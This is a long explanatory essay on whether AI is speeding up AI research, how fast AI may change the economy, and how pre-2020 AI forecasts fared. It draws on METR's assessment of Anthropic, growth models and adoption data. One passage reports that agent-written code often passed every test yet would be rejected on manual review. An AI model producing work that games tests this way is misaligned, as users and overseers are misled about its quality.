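Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate AI, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best one of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that AI has better judgement than people, but the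 increase suggests that the models' judgement is improving.

In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

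If research mostly requires choosing the right problem, none of this would speed up AI progress very much. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, but the only way to test it is to measure how fast the company's models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

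METR got the chance to do so in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, working the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

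METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
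| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it doesn't include the choice of method, and some reasonable choices make the acceleration almost disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that a single jump with an otherwise unchanged rate no longer fits the data.

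METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

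Outsiders can't check the 80% figure and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of specific bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers. This is believable, since a method that doubles the rate of progress would be very valuable to a rival.

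There are some grounds for that trust. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. However, METR admits that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

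### Why a doubling may require ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Compute did not grow any faster, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
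2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and computing for experiments grew no faster, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. A gain that large over 16 index points would also have met Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the staff were using newer models, which presumably score higher on the index, so the gain per point was probably still below 15%.

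Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the feedback would have to stay strong even as ideas become harder to find and experiments compete for computers. A year of doubled progress at one company is not enough evidence that it would.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

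### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that feedback from AI doing AI research is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up. He suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, which would mean that its speed-up is the same one OpenAI had in 2024, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then, and he asks why a very similar change at Anthropic should need a different explanation.

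His account fits the lower estimate for all developers. If OpenAI had already sped up during METR's earlier period, the industry as a whole would show a smaller speed-up after October 2025. METR offers other explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) instead fitted METR's data with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This also fits quite well, and it leaves less acceleration to attribute to feedback. But there are only a few models on each side of the jump, so we can't tell from the data which version is right.

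Future models should help to settle the question. If strong research feedback is at work, progress should keep speeding up. If Anthropic simply adopted a better training method, progress should stay at its new rate. (A steady rate would not rule out feedback altogether, because on Cotra's account it already takes more and more AI labour just to keep up the pace.)

### Davidson's three stages

Tom Davidson, whose earlier model included the effect of AI on AI research, breaks the feedback loop into stages. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he asks how much METR's findings should change one's view of each stage.

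- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Labour seems to have grown a great deal while AI ability rose by what used to be two years' progress. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
- **More labour produces more research in total.** Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster, so labour can't be almost useless without extra computing. But computing could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He raises his estimate only slightly.
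- **More research produces better AI.** Some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably came from AI becoming easier to improve, so he thinks this stage is a bit stronger too.

This breakdown implies that a sceptic who accepts that progress has doubled but denies that AI labour caused it must believe that ordinary research has become more productive, unless hiring or computing for experiments also sped up. More productive research would also strengthen the loop. For nostalgebraist, the gain would come from reinforcement learning and might not be repeatable.

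Davidson sees the report as clear evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he thinks "could still go either way". That seems right, because the published data describe the loop's strength while people still do part of the work and computing is still growing quickly. An explosion requires the loop to stay strong once people do none of the work and computing no longer grows quickly.

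### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies could also deliberately weaken the loop. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would just change who was in the lead. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. At the time, METR's staff were halfway through measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

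In November Anthropic acted alone, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continued during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference.

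Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The wait would make little difference while a new generation takes months, but more if generations became shorter. If successive generations took four months, two months, one month and so on, infinitely many would fit into eight months. With a two-week wait added to each, there could never be more than about 26 a year, so if each generation improved AI by the same factor, growth could not stay faster than exponential. Training runs, which take several months, limit growth in the same way as long as each generation needs a new one. But the two-week wait applies only to Anthropic, and a rival that skipped it could overtake the company.

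## How soon does greater AI ability change the economy?

A new technology changes the economy only after people have built products with it, bought them and reorganised their work around them. This took about 40 years for electricity in American factories. If AI took as long, human-level AI in 2030 would not transform the economy until about 2070, more than a generation after 2026.

### Electric motors in old factories

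Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. Yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article about the economic historian Paul David. David used this history in *Computer and Dynamo* and a better-known 1990 article to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

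History News Network describes the factories David had in mind. One huge steam engine drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked several floors around it. Electrification then happened in two steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts and the building. This saved some fuel and changed little else.
2. Later they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a cheap single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the rest.

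Most of the gain came from the second step, which usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, electricity reached half of factory power in about 1920, which is also when the gains in productivity began.

David's comparison held up well for computers. American productivity growth picked up a few years after he wrote, and economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of yearly growth in the late 1990s. It is less clear that the 40-year delay applies to AI, because part of it was the time buildings took to wear out, and people can use chatbots in existing offices.

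### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the best-known argument that AI will also change the economy slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect transformative effects to take decades, which they present as the median outcome.

They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides of the same title.

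| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Products that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

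A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they would expect slow effects even if AI ability kept advancing rapidly. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. For example, if lawyers on both sides can write twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

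Deploying a tool gives people access to it, but diffusion also requires them to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so the example also supports the opposing view that diffusion can be quick once a product change removes the barrier. Narayanan's slides estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, which is the gain his figures imply, it would raise total labour productivity by between about 0.1% and 0.9%.

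Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a 2025 footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan moved that exception into his main argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

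The reply *AI is not normal technology* objects that a slow start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI remains a tool or becomes a substitute for workers. A company has to reorganise to get the most out of a tool, but it can hire a capable person without redesigning anything. If an AI system could join a firm the way a new employee does, much of the delay David described would disappear. New companies could also start with AI staff and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Licensing laws, liability and customers' distrust would still slow adoption, because they restrict who may do a job as well as which tools people use.

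### Machines in place of population growth

Some economic models predict much faster growth if machines can fully replace workers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He argued that economic growth sped up until about 1880 because more people had more ideas and more ideas supported more people, the same loop that is behind von Foerster's population formula. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

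The loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up. If AI can do people's work, including research, output can pay for more AI workers instead of more people, and the loop works again.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the condition for this. In a simplified form, with machines doing all the work:

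output = technology × capital^k

Here capital includes the computers that run AI, and k is the share of a doubling that output gains when capital doubles. Suppose output has just doubled, and people invest the same share of it as before:

1. Capital also doubles, which multiplies output by 2^k.
2. Research effort doubles too. In the long run this multiplies technology by 2^r, where r is about 0.32 for the American economy, according to Bloom and his colleagues' data on how hard ideas are to find.
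3. Together these multiply output by 2^(k + r). If k + r is more than 1, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, and growth speeds up.

When people do most of the work, k is only about 0.3, because extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. The sum is then 0.62, which is too low for the loop to speed up growth. If machines can do everything, k could be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3. Growth speeds up as long as k is above 0.68, so k doesn't have to reach 1, but AI must still be able to replace people in nearly all work. The model also leaves out the time needed to build factories or change laws.

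Erdil and Besiroglu found that the economy could grow more than 30% a year, even without new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough to build. They estimated that in 2023, hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $15,000. To grow that fast at that price, the world would have to invest a fifth of its income, which many countries already do. But if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the hardware would cost $150,000, and the world would have to invest all of its income. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, that cost would fall to about $9,000 in ten years. The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that software as efficient as the brain exists.

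### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He reasoned that computers could drive explosive growth only if they could easily replace other inputs. If that were happening, productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of capital made up of computers and software should all be rising.

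Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that extending the trends put the singularity roughly a century away. His data predate today's AI systems, so the results are mainly a baseline. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them without relying on what AI companies report about their models. But any warning from them could come late, because a share that grows exponentially from a very low level barely shows up in national statistics until late in its growth.

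### What could hold growth down

Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". In the most thorough survey he could find, economists expected output per person to grow by about 2% a year until 2100, although they weren't asked about advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, but their estimate, like Davidson's, is for the end of the century rather than the next 25 to 30 years.

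Erdil and Besiroglu think government restrictions on AI are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that allowed AI would gain so much. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s until the government gave up the bans in the 1840s. Still, the bans lasted about 60 years, and a rule that delayed AI for even half that time would push the predicted changes back by about a generation.

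Another objection is that a few tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks almost for free, and people move to the remaining 10%. Each of those tasks then gets ten times as many workers, so output rises at least tenfold. Output rises further if plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. Using a middling value for how far it can, Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold rise. The table applies their formula to other cases and shows the average growth rate if the gain arrives over 10, 20 or 30 years.

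| Tasks left to people | Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 15% a year | 7% a year | 5% a year |
| 25% | 16-fold | 32% a year | 15% a year | 10% a year |
| 10% | 100-fold | 58% a year | 26% a year | 17% a year |

A 100-fold rise must take less than about 17½ years to average more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible. The table also assumes almost unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million brain-sized AI workers.

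Annual growth can be far below Davidson's 30% threshold and still transform society. Coyle cites scenarios from Anthropic in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. At the fastest of these rates, output would rise about 36-fold in 25 years. The threshold is therefore a poor test of whether AI has transformed the economy.

### Whole projects and usable code

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work than most benchmarks. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it by giving AI agents real freelance projects from fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

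The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. People judge these results, which weakens the objection that AI improves only at tasks a computer can score. But the index measures ability, not adoption. A client who gives AI a project still gets unsatisfactory work more than half the time, and has to check the work to know whether it is good enough. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a definite end, unlike much of what employees do.

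When recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests, project maintainers would still have rejected about half of them, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. So if 80% of an agent's changes pass the tests, perhaps only 40% are good enough to use. METR cautions that better prompting or human feedback could narrow this gap. In a small trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an earlier agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

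The same report describes an experiment in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. By early 2026, newer tools were speeding developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR could no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to do the work without AI. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes the measured gain too small.

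Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code is 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast, with the rest unchanged, would make the whole job only 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the number of releases by only about 56%. For a larger increase, AI has to take over design, testing and decisions about what to build. The extra releases would still add little value unless people wanted them.

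### Discoveries

Research might escape some of these delays, since a proof doesn't depend on customers adopting it. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. They counted every advance, whether or not AI had helped.

The clearest change was in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's count was running at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. In one database, the number of vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all vulnerabilities rose 45%, though attacks can come months or years after a disclosure.

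Mathematics seemed to have sped up somewhat, but the number of papers is a poor measure of the change. The number of combinatorics papers on a leading preprint server roughly doubled between January and July. Brand (2026) checked a wider sample in *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found no increase since 2022 in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithm efficiency, including the strength of a chess program and the exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. That exponent had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. Within months, OpenAI's models lowered it from 2.371 to 2.25, a fall about 50 times as large, and proved that it can go no lower. AI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis that autumn, so their findings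 on mathematics and algorithms are out of date.

These results are very strong evidence about ability but much weaker evidence about the economy. Methods that lower the matrix multiplication exponent have usually been faster only for matrices larger than anyone multiplies, and a proof about fluid flow doesn't by itself lead to a better aircraft. Similarly, someone still has to repair each software vulnerability that AI finds, and AI can now find them faster than some projects can handle.

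### Users and revenue

Surveys of AI adoption can support predictions of either fast or slow economic change, depending on what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a large Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that 22% expected to within six months. At that pace, half of firms would use it within about three years, whereas electric motors took two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business areas, which resembles putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been.

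Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% used it for some purpose by May 2026, but only a quarter of those users used it every day.

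National statistics don't yet show how soon greater AI ability changes the economy. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas first wrote that the gains found in individual studies were not appearing in national figures. He changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the economy-wide evidence "early and mixed".

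AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than productivity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers revenue to benchmarks because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. He calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold over a year.

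By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that tripled every year, it would reach 10% of world output in a little over four years. Either revenue growth slows sharply by about 2030, or AI becomes one of the largest parts of the economy. If AI becomes that large, it will be hard to argue that adoption takes many decades. A slowdown would be weaker evidence about the speed of adoption, because fast-growing companies always slow down eventually, and the price of AI may fall while its use keeps rising.

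### Ten, twenty or thirty years of delay

AI can change the economy within a generation only if it reaches the necessary ability early enough to leave time for adoption. The table uses two of the AGI forecasts mentioned earlier: 2029, from Google DeepMind's founder, and 2050, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

| Delay | Latest date for the ability | Change if AGI comes in 2029 | Change if AGI comes in 2050 |
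|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2041–2046 | 2039 | 2060 |
| 20 years | 2031–2036 | 2049 | 2070 |
| 30 years | 2021–2026 | 2059 | 2080 |

If AGI takes 10 years to change the economy, the claim holds as long as AGI arrives before the 2040s. If it takes 20 years, the claim holds only if AGI arrives within about ten years. If it takes 30 years, the claim fails even on the early forecast.

The time it takes to adopt AI affects the date of economic change more than most of the quantities that forecasters argue about, and it matters more the faster AI improves. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring a horizon 1,000 times as long postpones the date by only three years, while increasing the adoption delay from 10 years to 30 postpones it by 20.

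Adding the whole delay to the date of AGI is probably too pessimistic, though. The 40 years for electricity ran from the first power stations, when motors were still too crude to run a modern factory. People have been learning to use AI since at least 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and a 30-year delay from then would end in 2052. The change will come to different industries at different times, since programmers and AI companies are already well into adapting, while hospitals and courts have hardly begun.

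The delay also applies to only some of the predicted futures. Human-level AI or superintelligence could exist in a laboratory long before most firms used it, and its developers could use it for research immediately. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from the economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. That is possible if AI can also do the slow work of designing products, building factories and reorganising firms. The strongest evidence so far comes from mathematics and software, where AI needs the least help from the rest of the economy.

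## How did AI forecasts made before 2020 turn out?

Since the first computers, people have been predicting that human-level AI is 10 to 50 years away, so many of their deadlines have passed. The table lists the best-known predictions made before 1995.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Deadline | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A computer fools 30% of judges in a five-minute conversation | about 2000 | Happened in the 2020s | Estimate of the programming work |
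| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 | Early programs |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed | A guess |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed | Early programs |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed | Reasoning about brains |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | Missed | Early programs |
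| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed | Trend in hardware |

Only the last of these forecasts was based on a measured trend. The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s weren't extrapolating exponential growth, so their failures are weak evidence against doing that. They are much better evidence that experts can badly misjudge how far a promising machine is from a human mind.

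### From one summer to one generation

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought that ten people could make a "significant advance" in two months that summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds that the proposal was careful and that the organisers were as expert as anyone could then be. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English, which every child manages, would be far harder.

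Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, made four predictions in a 1957 lecture. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints their reasons, which were a handful of early successes. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another found proofs in logic, a third played a fair game of draughts, and a computer in Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few". He thought research was moving fast enough to justify the ten-year deadline, but he didn't measure its pace.

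The chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten. The theorem took nearly as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that a program solved in 1996. The prediction about music is hard to date, since Simon reported that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's work interesting. The prediction about psychology never came true.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016) found it in a text from 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving machinery. This argument is weak because, in economics, people have a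 comparative advantage in whatever they are *least* bad at compared with machines, even if machines do everything better.

I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion is discussed above, revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the century, and in 1970 he predicted one in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved about 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

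In 1962, Good reasoned that only about a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby were spent in human form, so he thought the main difficulty was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would cost many times more, and getting from a baby to the young Newton only slightly more. He estimated the total cost at 10^8.7 dollars, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He was unusually open about his uncertainty for the time, but his date ranges were still too narrow.

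In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them better, and handled algebra and ordinary language. A generation of 25 to 30 years from 1967 ended between 1992 and 1997. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes Minsky as saying in about 1997 that "we really haven't progressed too far toward a truly intelligent machine". He thought researchers had produced "dumb specialists in small domains" instead.

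In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He relied largely on the trend in decades of computer hardware data. Because Charles Platt had already complained that AI was always thirty years away, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but 2030 has not yet arrived, and as of late 2026 that date no longer looks eccentric.

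### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser tested the popular view that AI researchers have always promised too much. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

His best example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too. It misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as almost ready to explore the Moon on its own for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

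Minsky's colleagues were also less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence.

| Expected wait | Share of scientists | End of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

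Only the largest group's answer could still be right. Nearly three-quarters of the scientists expected to wait more than 20 years, although the field's most famous members had been promising much faster progress.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was another early sceptic. He wrote in 1963 that predictions are usually too conservative, because people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while science and technology grow exponentially. He also correctly expected electronic components to shrink greatly within a decade. But he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, mainly because nobody knew how to connect such components into something like a brain.

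In a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. Armstrong and colleagues call these criticisms astonishingly prescient for someone with no training in AI. But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. He asked what researchers could do to build intelligent ones, and answered, "Nothing directly". This view was at least as wrong as Minsky's forecast, since later systems that translate, converse and prove theorems run on digital computers.

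After about 1973, few experts predicted human-level AI. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. One configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment coined the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 meeting, where they warned their colleagues against overclaiming.

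A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three that individuals made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three were based on comparing trends in computing power with an estimate of the brain's computing power. So hardware-based predictions of AI's arrival spread only after the forecasts based on early programs had failed.

Muehlhauser is right that the optimism was neither constant nor universal, but that does little to improve the reputation of dated forecasts. The vast majority of early AI papers gave no dates, and sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish any. Someone looking for a date in 1967 would mostly have found ones that turned out to be wrong.

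### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study of such forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature from 1950 onwards, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if they gave a year with a 50% chance.

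There were good reasons to expect these forecasts to do poorly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts AI in 2040 may never get that feedback.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular suspicions about how people choose their dates.

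The Maes-Garreau law, named by the magazine editor Kevin Kelly in 2007, holds that forecasters place AI just within their own lifetimes, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of the expected death, about 18% would land that close by chance. The law also implies that older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but a later analysis, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

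The evidence better supports the other suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They concluded that experts were no different from anyone else. They also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and suspected that the newer ones had the same flaws.

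Both comparisons turned out to be faulty. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet for the first comparison had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they gave reasons on some occasions and relied on their own authority on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

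Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual field.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

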